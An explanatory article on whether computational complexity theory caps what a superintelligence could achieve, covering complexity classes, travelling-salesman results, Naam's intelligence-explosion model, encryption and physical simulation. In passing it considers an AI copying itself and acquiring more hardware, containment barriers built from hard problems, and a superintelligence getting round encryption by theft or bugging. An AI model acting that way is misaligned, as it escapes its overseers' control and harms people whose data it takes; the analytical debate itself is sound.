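# Physical simulation and long-range planning: do complexity limits cap what a superintelligence could do?

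## Superintelligence, and how computer science measures difficulty

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. In an early definition from 1997, quoted in LessWrong's *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. In September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order applies the new name to everything US law already counts as AI, which includes fairly simple prediction software. Arguments about the limits of intelligence concern Bostrom's sense of the word, which sets a far higher threshold.

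Those arguments draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Critics such as the technology writer Ramez Naam have used the theory to argue that a superintelligence would be weaker than many people expect. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, argues that the theory does not imply this.

The feats in dispute come from several sources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2008 that a superintelligence could arrive at general relativity as a candidate theory after seeing three webcam frames of a falling apple. The essay *10 quick takes about AGI* leaves open whether a few frames would be enough. Yudkowsky has also described an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders the ones it wants from laboratories by email, and uses them to build self-replicating nanomachines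 that work the first time. A one-shot design is one that works when first built, with no experiments made for it beforehand. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* credits such a system with strategic planning good enough to reach distant goals against intelligent opponents. That would mean carrying long plans through uncertain events and out-planning governments and companies. The idea of simulating the whole physical world is much older. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that could calculate the entire future from the present positions of all things and the forces acting on them. Smaller versions of this feat include calculating a new material's properties from quantum mechanics and forecasting the weather or the path of a pinball. The last feat is playing chess and Go, at which machines already beat every human, partly by lookahead, which means examining the sequences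 of moves and replies that could follow each choice.

### Growth rates

Complexity theorists describe a problem by the way its cost grows. Let n be the size of the input, for instance the number of stops on a delivery round or the number of atoms in a molecule, and count the elementary steps that an algorithm takes. A computer that can afford a trillion steps, and another a million times more powerful, can handle inputs of these sizes:

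| Steps needed | Largest n with a trillion steps | Largest n with a million times more |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 trillion | 1 million trillion |
| n² | 1 million | 1 billion |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 59 |
| n! (1 × 2 × 3 × … × n) | 14 | 19 |

If a problem of size n takes n³ steps, a million times more computing power multiplies the largest n solvable in a given time by 100, because 100³ is a million. If the problem takes 2ⁿ steps, each unit added to n doubles the work. A million is roughly twenty doublings, so the same extra power adds about 20 to n, whatever n was before.

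An algorithm's running time is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, and theorists treat problems with polynomial-time algorithms as efficiently solvable. An exponential running time such as 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial as n grows. A problem is intractable if an algorithm could solve it in principle but not with any realistic amount of time and hardware.

Polynomial problems can be intractable too. The textbook method for finding the quickest route between every pair of points in a network takes about n³ steps. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that Josh Alman and Virginia Williams reduced this to n^2.9995 in October 2026, with the crucial idea coming from an Anthropic model. For a network with a billion points, the new method still takes about 10²⁷ steps, or some 31 years on a machine that does a billion billion steps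 a second. That is about 1 per cent less than the textbook method, before any overheads. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a problem requires a minimum number of steps. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) described an OpenAI proof that multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, if the method uses only ordinary arithmetic. For tables with a trillion rows and columns, that minimum alone would take the same machine about 16 years.

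Growth rates also leave out constant factors, meaning the speed of the hardware and the quality of the code. Gwern points out that these can change a running time by several orders of magnitude, so two methods in the same row of the table may differ a thousandfold in practice.

### The complexity classes

A complexity class is a set of problems grouped by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input size, n. The problems in the main classes are yes-or-no questions that cover inputs of every size, so a single puzzle or map does not belong to a class.

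P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A satnav solves one when it checks whether any route gets the driver home within half an hour. As people find better algorithms, they learn that more problems are in P. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. Theorists had known since the mid-1970s that this problem was in the larger class NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur proved that it was in P.

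NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Sudoku, on grids of any size, is the usual example. Filling in a large grid may be very hard, but checking a finished one only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Everything in P is also in NP, since anyone who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer quickly. The definition requires an easy check only when a solution exists. A finished grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a Sudoku has none.

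NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP, in the sense that an efficient algorithm for one of them would give an efficient algorithm for all of NP. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which a parcel company faces when it plans its daily deliveries. The task is to find the shortest round trip that visits each place on a list once, given the distances between the places.

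PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A limit on memory is less restrictive than the same limit on time because a program can erase memory and reuse it. The sliding-car puzzle Rush Hour, in which the player moves cars and lorries until one particular car can leave the board, is a PSPACE problem when the board can be any size. The shortest solution can take exponentially many moves, but a program can determine whether a solution exists without storing the whole sequence.

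EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given chess position, if the board and number of pieces can grow without limit.

A problem can be NP-hard without taking 2ⁿ steps to solve. The standard test case is 3-SAT, which asks whether n switches can be set to satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition names three switches and a position for each, and holds if at least one of them is in its named position. For years many theorists assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow as a true exponential in n, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows more slowly than any true exponential but faster than any polynomial. The algorithm has little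 practical use so far. Earlier algorithms needed about 1.307ⁿ steps. If the new formula is taken at face value, with natural logarithms and no hidden constants, OpenAI's algorithm needs fewer steps only beyond about a million switches, where both step counts have more than 100,000 digits.

### Reductions, and what theorists have proved

Theorists usually show that a problem is hard by reducing another hard problem to it. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer.

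Given a map of n towns with roads between some of them, deciding whether a round trip along the roads can pass through every town exactly once is NP-hard. This question becomes a travelling salesman problem if the distance between two towns is set at 1 when a road joins them and 2 when none does. A round trip has n legs, so its length is n if every leg follows a road and at least n + 1 otherwise. An efficient method for finding shortest tours would therefore answer the road question efficiently too, which makes the travelling salesman problem NP-hard as well. The translation has to start from the problem already known to be hard. Translating an easy problem into the travelling salesman problem would not show that the latter is hard, because easy problems can also be solved in needlessly difficult ways.

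In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found the first problem to which every problem in NP can be reduced. The problem is to decide whether some setting of a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking a proposed solution is a series of simple logical operations, so Cook and Levin could write the entire run of any polynomial-time checking program as one formula, which can be made true exactly when some solution would pass the check. An efficient way to solve such formulas would therefore solve every problem in NP efficiently.

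P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXPTIME, using a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The proof uses a question about a program whose text is n characters long: if the program receives its own text as input, does it fail to answer "yes" within 2ⁿ steps? An exponential-time computer can find out by running the program for that many steps. Suppose a polynomial-time program, Q, could also answer the question correctly for every program. Adding meaningless comments to Q increases n, and with enough of them 2ⁿ exceeds Q's running time on its own text. If Q then answers "yes" when given that text, it has done so within 2ⁿ steps, so the correct answer was "no". If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes". Q is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists, and the question belongs to EXPTIME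 but not to P.

At least one real jump in difficulty therefore lies between P and EXPTIME, though nobody has proved where. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that the question remains open. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but that result concerns how hard certain polynomials are to compute and does not settle P versus NP.

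A hardness result is less certain when it depends on an unproven conjecture. The claim that no efficient algorithm solves the travelling salesman problem in every case, for example, assumes that P ≠ NP. The corresponding claim for chess on boards of unlimited size needs no such assumption. Reductions show that this version of chess is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME, so an efficient algorithm for it would contradict the theorem that P ≠ EXPTIME.

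### Worst cases, typical cases and near misses

Hardness results of this kind are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for the travelling salesman problem must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may look nothing like a map that anyone wants to drive. Cook, in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, complains that people commonly skip this step and conclude that realistic examples are beyond exact solution. (This is William Cook of the University of Waterloo, not Stephen Cook.)

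The Washington Post once reported that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, which is about right if the laptop checks all of the roughly 26 billion billion possible tours. Faster methods can solve much larger problems. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes how William Cook and three colleagues solved a problem where the number of possible tours is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. They found a tour of all the bars and proved that no other order would save even one second of the estimated 178 days of walking.

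Their method uses two programs. One searches for good tours by repeatedly rearranging parts of the best tour so far. The other calculates a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. It starts by allowing the salesman to split, so that half of him may take one road out of a city and half another, as long as the fractions arriving at each city add up to one and so do the fractions leaving it. Computers can solve this relaxed problem quickly, and its best solution cannot be longer than the shortest real tour, because every real tour also obeys the relaxed rules. The program then adds rules that all real tours satisfy but the current split solution breaks, which gradually raises the bound. When the added rules stop helping, the program divides the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain road and tours that don't. Once the lower bound equals the length of the best tour found, that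 tour is the shortest.

Closing the gap can take far longer than finding the tour. Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and by June the lower bound was within a hundredth of one per cent of its length. According to Eurasia Review, proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004 and used about 85 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Processor time also depends on more than the number of stops. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* lists 250 years for a tour of 49,687 British pubs, solved in 2018, and only 97 years for 57,912 Dutch monuments, solved in 2021. Some of that difference must come from the team's growing experience, but individual maps also vary in difficulty.

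Average-case hardness is the difficulty of instances drawn from a given distribution, and it can differ greatly from worst-case hardness. Quicksort, a common sorting method, takes around n² steps on the worst lists of n items but around n log n on randomly shuffled ones, and Gwern notes that it is usually faster than rivals with a better worst case. A cipher, by contrast, is useful only if nearly every randomly chosen key is hard to crack. A proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself guarantee this, because the hard instances might be rare.

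The other way to escape a worst-case result is to accept an approximation, which is close to the exact answer and usually takes far less computation to find. In 2020 Cook and Helsgaun announced a tour of 2,079,471 stars. The University of Waterloo's *2,079,471 stars* gives its length as 28,884,352 parsecs and reports a proof that the shortest possible tour is no more than 213.4 parsecs shorter. The same proportional error on a drive from New York to Los Angeles would be half a city block. *1,331,906,450 Stars* describes a later tour by Applegate, Cook and Helsgaun that is within 0.4 per cent of the shortest possible. The team attributes most of that gap to a weak lower bound rather than to the tour.

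Guarantees that hold for every input are harder to get. On maps where a detour through a third town is never shorter than the direct road, a method that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest. *The Integrality Gap of the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2025) describes a later algorithm by Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan as a breakthrough. That algorithm improved on the factor of 1.5 in roughly the thirty-sixth decimal place. If the distances can be anything, no fast algorithm can give even a very loose guarantee unless P = NP. Suppose that, on the earlier map of towns and roads, the distance between towns without a road is 1,000n instead of 2. The shortest tour is then either exactly n or more than 1,000n, so an algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 would still answer the NP-hard road question.

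For some problems, theorists know exactly where approximation stops being easy. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. An efficient algorithm from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best split would. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing a slightly higher percentage is NP-hard and that similar thresholds hold for a large family of other problems. These results again describe the worst case, so a particular class may be easy to split.

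### Three ways a prediction can fail

Complexity theory deals with only one obstacle to predicting the world, the computational limit, where the data determine the answer but calculating it would take too many steps. Prediction also faces an information limit when the available data do not determine the answer, so no amount of calculation can recover it. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. This puts a horizon on prediction, a time beyond which even tiny errors in measuring the present make the forecast useless.

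## The argument that hard problems cap any intelligence

A theorem that a problem needs some minimum number of steps applies to every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. A superintelligence running on a computer would be running an algorithm, so the minimum would apply to it too. Faster hardware helps little when the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the feats credited to superintelligence depend on solving such problems, a machine far cleverer than any human would get only slightly further than humans do.

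This argument dates back to at least August 2005, when Phil Goetz suggested on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, that complexity was a reason not to fear "UFAI" (unfriendly AI). Goetz reasoned that an AI becomes more intelligent by adding layers of abstraction or more knowledge, and that both make the cost of reasoning grow exponentially with the number of things it reasons about. People could therefore stop an AI from outthinking them by giving it a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power. Mikko Särelä (2005), in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI*, agreed that complexity theory mattered, because many interesting problems are NP-hard and an AI would have no "philosopher's stone" for calculating faster than calculation allows. But Särelä added that limiting an AI's computing power would achieve little if the problems that matter have good approximations.

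Ramez Naam made the argument at greater length in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, which Hertling (2014) answered in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam was arguing against the "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still in less time, and so on until machines far surpass humans. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he calls this almost certainly wrong, because most real-world problems, such as protein folding, get disproportionately harder as they grow.

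Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, applied similar reasoning to jobs, arguing that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who push back that boundary "need never fear for lack of work". Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in the same sense, and computers already play both better than any human. The same distinction applies in mathematics, where finding proofs is hard in general but a particular theorem may still be provable. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that an Anthropic mathematician produced with the company's Claude model in November 2026.

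Keith Adams, an engineer who helped found Facebook's AI laboratory, makes the broadest version of the case in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. He argues that nobody can prove theorems about what "intelligence" can achieve, because the word has no agreed mathematical meaning. Hardness does have one, and it is a property of the problem, so it stays the same however clever the solver is. Adams suggests that engineers could build barriers around AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against eavesdroppers, and that many such barriers already exist in nature. He does not claim to have worked out how to turn cryptography into AI safety.

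Adams is right that a hardness theorem applies to every solver. But the problems Adams lists, such as the travelling salesman problem, are hard only if P ≠ NP, and then only in the worst case. Their hardness limits a superintelligence only where its goal depends on solving the hard cases exactly.

### Naam's calculation

Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that the work a designer can do is proportional to its intelligence. In the original post, Naam imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the human team that built it. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI can do 2 units of work, which is enough to design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41. Its successor would therefore be only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI itself.

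This calculation contains a mistake. By the same rule, the human team could have built only a mind of intelligence 1, but the example starts with it having built one of intelligence 2. If 1 unit of work is enough for a mind of 2, then 2 units are enough for 2√2, or 2.83, which is 41 per cent better than the first AI. The next generation reaches 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent, and the sequence levels off at 4, double the first AI's intelligence. Naam's updated post gives these corrected figures, with the first gain stated as 40 per cent.

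The level at which progress stops depends heavily on the assumed cost:

| Work needed to design a mind of intelligence N | Highest level reached (human team = 1, first AI = 2) |
|---|---|
| N | No limit |
| N^1.1 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 8 |
| N² | 4 |
| N³ | 2.8 |

Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty grows linearly or very close to it. Any faster growth does produce a ceiling in this model, but some of the ceilings are very high. Gwern argues that Naam uses the wrong test, because the people who predicted an intelligence explosion were concerned that intelligence would stop far above the human level, and they never required it to grow forever.

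Gwern also points out that an AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with almost no design work, so the 70 per cent figure does not hold. Copies could share the research too. If it divides neatly among them, four copies of the first AI in the corrected model could do 8 units of work in total and design a mind of intelligence 5.66, above the supposed limit of 4.

Running the copies takes more hardware, and Naam's model holds hardware fixed. Gwern sees no reason for an AI to accept that restriction when companies already control millions of processors. If the available computing power doubles with each generation, intelligence in the N² version of the model has no ceiling and nearly doubles each time.

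The chip industry is a real example of such a loop. Naam describes how Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. The time chips take to double in capacity has stayed roughly constant. Särelä noted in 2005 that capacity doubled about every two years, but that the computer time and human effort that went into each generation also grew exponentially. With both growing, the loop produced steady progress for decades without a takeoff.

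Researchers now study the question for AI software. *the ai explosion might never happen* describes two possible outcomes when better software does more of the research on software. If the returns to research are above a threshold, each doubling comes sooner than the last even on fixed hardware, at least until the returns fall, but if they are below it, each doubling takes longer. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds an intermediate case, in which self-improvement speeds up progress by some multiple without causing runaway growth.

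"Design a mind of intelligence N" is not a defined computational problem, so complexity theory cannot be used to decide between these cases. Adams's complaint that intelligence has no technical meaning also applies to Naam's N.

### From hard problems to small effects

Gwern reconstructs the general argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in hard complexity classes.
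2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

It follows that no single AI would have much effect. The argument's last assumption is that many AIs together would not have much effect either. Gwern considers all five premises questionable or false.

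The claim that most tasks are hard rests on confusing a general problem with the instances people need to solve. Satisfiability, for example, is "solved all the time in practice", according to Ryan Williams, an MIT complexity theorist quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, although no known method is significantly faster than 2ⁿ in the worst case. The usual programs set variables one at a time and work out what each choice forces. When they reach a contradiction, they trace it back to the choices responsible and add a condition that forbids that combination, which can eliminate an enormous number of settings. Gwern cites a planning program by Jussi Rintanen that turned a satellite-scheduling task into a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. It found a valid plan in 14.5 seconds, excluding the translation, without undoing a choice.

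Theorists' attitudes have changed accordingly. Students used to learn that they could give up on a problem once they had shown it to be among the hardest in NP. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Lance Fortnow now treats that result as a reason to start trying other approaches.

One way to handle a hard problem is to accept an approximate answer, as with the tours of the stars. Another is to use randomness. Suppose someone wants to know whether a long algebraic expression always equals zero. Multiplying it out may take exponential time, but a computer can substitute random numbers instead. If the expression is not always zero, and the numbers are drawn from a set at least twice as large as the expression's degree, each test gives zero at most half the time. Twenty independent tests reduce the chance of a mistake to less than one in a million.

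An algorithm can also exploit something special about its input. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs around n log n comparisons. But if the list holds a billion people's ages in whole years, a program can count the people of each age, which takes about n steps.

Changing the problem is often easier than solving it. If a warehouse robot is bad at finding its way around, the owner can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car can carry laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Gwern also expects machines to take on tasks that people would never attempt, such as working out from a photograph's pixels alone where it was taken.

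More hardware helps most with polynomial problems. Quantum computers offer much larger gains on certain exponential problems, but only those with structure they can exploit. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2008. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer never has an exponential advantage over an ordinary one when the input is random data.

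The premise that the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances is correct for a 2ⁿ method if the agent's only advantage is speed. A thousandfold speed-up adds only about 10 to n. A better algorithm can increase n by much more. With a trillion steps, trying every setting solves 3-SAT problems with 39 switches, while the 1.307ⁿ method solves problems with about 103, leaving aside constant factors. The premise doesn't account for the possibility that a superintelligence might be much better than humans at finding such methods.

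A small improvement brings a small reward in some settings and a large one in others. A delivery route that is half a per cent shorter saves about half a per cent of the fuel, but a runner who is a fraction of a second faster can win the race. Gwern points out that haulage companies have profit margins of a few per cent, so a planner that eliminated another 1 or 2 per cent of waste would give its owner a major advantage over rivals. Gwern also compares humans with cats. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans have transformed the planet and cats have not. Humans did so largely through culture and cooperation, so the comparison is weak evidence about what one very clever mind could do.

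Small advantages can also build up over time. An agent that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, it does so in 90 per cent. Sheer numbers matter too, because training a human expert takes decades, whereas a program can run on as many machines as its owner can afford. Gwern argues that billions of copies of ordinary human minds would change the world, even if none of them could solve a larger travelling salesman problem than anyone can today.

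These objections defeat the claim that AI must have small effects, since that claim depends on every premise being true, but they do not show that any particular feat is possible. For example, an AI might transform the economy and still be unable to predict next year's weather.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that to defeat humanity, robots would only need imperfect rules of thumb that work better than the ones evolution gave humans. They would not need to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. P ≠ NP would limit brains and computers alike, so it does not rule out one overtaking the other.

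A problem's formal hardness is still evidence that it is difficult in practice. Problems with fast general algorithms, such as sorting, are nearly always easy, while problems without them, such as simulating quantum mechanics exactly in chemistry, often take a great deal of computation. The evidence is stronger when the hardness applies to typical cases and approximate answers, and much weaker when it applies only to exact answers in the worst case. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, but it does give a good example of how counting possibilities can mislead. An engineer who tried arrangements at random would never finish designing a processor, but people design processors all the time because they understand how the parts work.

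### What AI proved about hardness in 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced some results that strengthen the argument for limits and others that weaken it. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture strengthens it, because it shows limits on how far approximation can get around a hardness result. Even a superintelligence could not beat those limits in every case unless P = NP. The proof also came much sooner than specialists expected. William Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), recalls thinking in January that it would take another 10 to 20 years.

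According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, hundreds of papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, including some that used it to argue that no faster algorithm existed for other problems. The hypothesis has been refuted, so those arguments no longer work, but very little has changed in practice. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10,000 variables, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat the satisfiability programs people already use.

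Other new algorithms speed up tasks that were already in P. Linear programming means choosing quantities, such as how much of each product a factory should make, to get the best total within a set of limits. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had found an efficient algorithm for it whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects every building on a site. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a new algorithm for it whose running time is proportional to the size of the network, and whose main ideas came from AI. Neither problem was a plausible barrier to superintelligence, because both could already be solved quickly.

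Two results from the same month each pair a faster algorithm with a proof that nobody can do much better. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes OpenAI's method for multiplying tables of numbers, whose growth rate of n^2.25 matches the proven minimum. For tables with 10,000 rows, it would reduce the textbook method's trillion multiplications to around a billion, ignoring constant factors. The fast Fourier transform, which separates a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies, went from n log n steps to about n√log n, again with a matching minimum. That makes it about four and a half times faster for a million samples, also ignoring constant factors. An AI can discover both algorithms, but its successors cannot improve on their growth rates using the same kinds of arithmetic.

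P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The nearest result is the pair of proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which concern two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. If a two-by-two table has a and b in the top row and c and d below, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, you multiply together one entry from each row and column, and do this for every possible choice of entries. The permanent is the sum of all these products, and the determinant is the same sum with half of the products given a minus sign. If the table uses 1s and 0s to record which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job they can do.

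Computers can find the determinant of a table of numbers in polynomial time. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's minimum as 2 to the power of (log n)^(4/3), up to a constant in the exponent. If that constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the proof shows only that a table with 1,000 rows needs at least about 3 million operations. The best known methods take around 2^1,000 operations, and mathematicians suspect that the true minimum is far higher than the one they can prove.

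The result does not settle P versus NP because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. They can also inspect individual digits and choose what to do next, and some program might use those abilities to calculate the permanent quickly. Fortnow therefore thinks P versus NP remains far out of reach for humans and machines. Aaronson disagrees. According to Root.cz, the November results made him feel for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Most theorists already assume P ≠ NP, so a proof would barely change what anyone expects a superintelligence to be able to do, whereas a practical algorithm showing that P = NP would change those expectations a great deal.

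### Encryption

Fortnow finds it hard to name a real-world problem, other than breaking codes, that still needs P = NP. Codes are different because their designers choose instances that are hard on average, whereas problems such as planning delivery routes aren't designed to be hard.

RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Its user multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone who learned the two primes could read the user's messages, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find them. The difficulty of factoring is well tested but unproven. Factoring is in NP, since multiplying the primes confirms the answer, but nobody has shown that it is NP-hard, so a fast method could exist even if P ≠ NP. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Axios that a proof that P = NP would make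 almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice, because the algorithm might be too slow to use.

AI has made some progress against real ciphers. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found weaknesses in an old form of RSA that uses 1024-bit numbers (about 300 digits). The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not seem to have weakened encryption. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Williams asked OpenAI about this early on, and the company had checked and was reasonably sure that encryption was unaffected.

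Rumours have gone further than the published results. Aaronson wrote in late November that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were holding back major discoveries in cryptography. Over the following weekend, Quanta reports, people speculated online that Anthropic could factor large numbers quickly. The company then announced an attack on a different, little-used cipher. The attack would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe.

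Some encryption is unbreakable, however intelligent the attacker. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, an eavesdropper who tries every possible key will recover every possible message of that length, with nothing to show which one was sent. This is an information limit, so neither faster algorithms nor a proof that P = NP would help.

Even perfect encryption protects a message only in transit. Gwern lists some ways the US National Security Agency has got round ciphers without breaking them: intercepting computers in the post to install bugs, stealing keys, exploiting software faults, and tapping the cables between data centres where companies left their own traffic unencrypted. A superintelligence that wanted to read someone's messages could try all of these methods before trying to break the encryption by factoring large numbers.

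## Simulating the whole physical world

Later writers called Laplace's imaginary intellect "Laplace's demon." To match it, a superintelligence would need to know the laws of physics and the present state of the world, and have enough computing power to calculate what happens next.

### The laws

Yudkowsky's claim about the falling apple comes from *That Alien Message*, a short story in which people receive a stream of bits from space. They realise that it is a picture because it roughly repeats itself after 16,384 bits and neighbouring groups of 32 bits resemble each other. Yudkowsky argues that evidence contains far more information than humans usually get out of it. He claims that a superintelligence watching the apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics".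 It might need only one frame if the picture showed a bent blade of grass.

A webcam taking 30 frames a second would record the apple at three heights. The second gap between them would be about 1.1 centimetres longer than the first, or 11 pixels if each pixel covers a millimetre, so three frames are enough to measure the apple's acceleration. But they can't show that the acceleration is constant, because any three heights fit some constant acceleration exactly. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a summary of the story, makes a milder claim, that one or two frames reveal something like Galileo's rule that the distance fallen grows as the square of the time. But two frames contain only one gap, so the AI would need some other clue, such as how blurred the apple is.

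The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues that no intelligence could derive Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's, from a video of two falling apples. Newton's law says that all masses attract each other, but the apples move downwards at the same rate and not towards each other, which looks like evidence against it. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

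The apples do attract each other, but very weakly. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, Newton's formula gives a force of

F = Gm²/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, so each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres in 10 seconds, or roughly a millionth of a pixel. The acceleration in titotal's post is ten times too low. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after a little over a day, rather than the five days given in the post. The error doesn't change titotal's conclusion, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the gravitational force between the apples. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, he needed a 160 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

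The webcam could not test the form of the law either. Gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million for each metre of height, so a force that falls off with distance would look constant on the video. General relativity changes Newton's prediction for the apple by roughly one part in a billion, which is less than the width of an atom over a two-centimetre fall. Physicists used astronomy to tell the two theories apart. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) describes how general relativity accounted for an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree), and how observers of a solar eclipse in 1919 confirmed that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives.

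Yudkowsky's defenders reply with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observations as a hypothesis and gives a program L bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ. It then discards programs whose output contradicts the data and divides the probability among the rest in proportion to their weights. A theory that takes 100 more bits to write down than another starts out 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times less likely and needs 100 bits of evidence to catch up.

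On this view, three frames are a lot of data, because a single frame can contain millions of bits, while the fundamental laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte. The rule also ignores how long a program takes to run, so it doesn't penalize general relativity for being hard to calculate with. The theory's main equation is very short in the language of curved geometry, and some defenders think the whole theory may be about as simple as Newton's.

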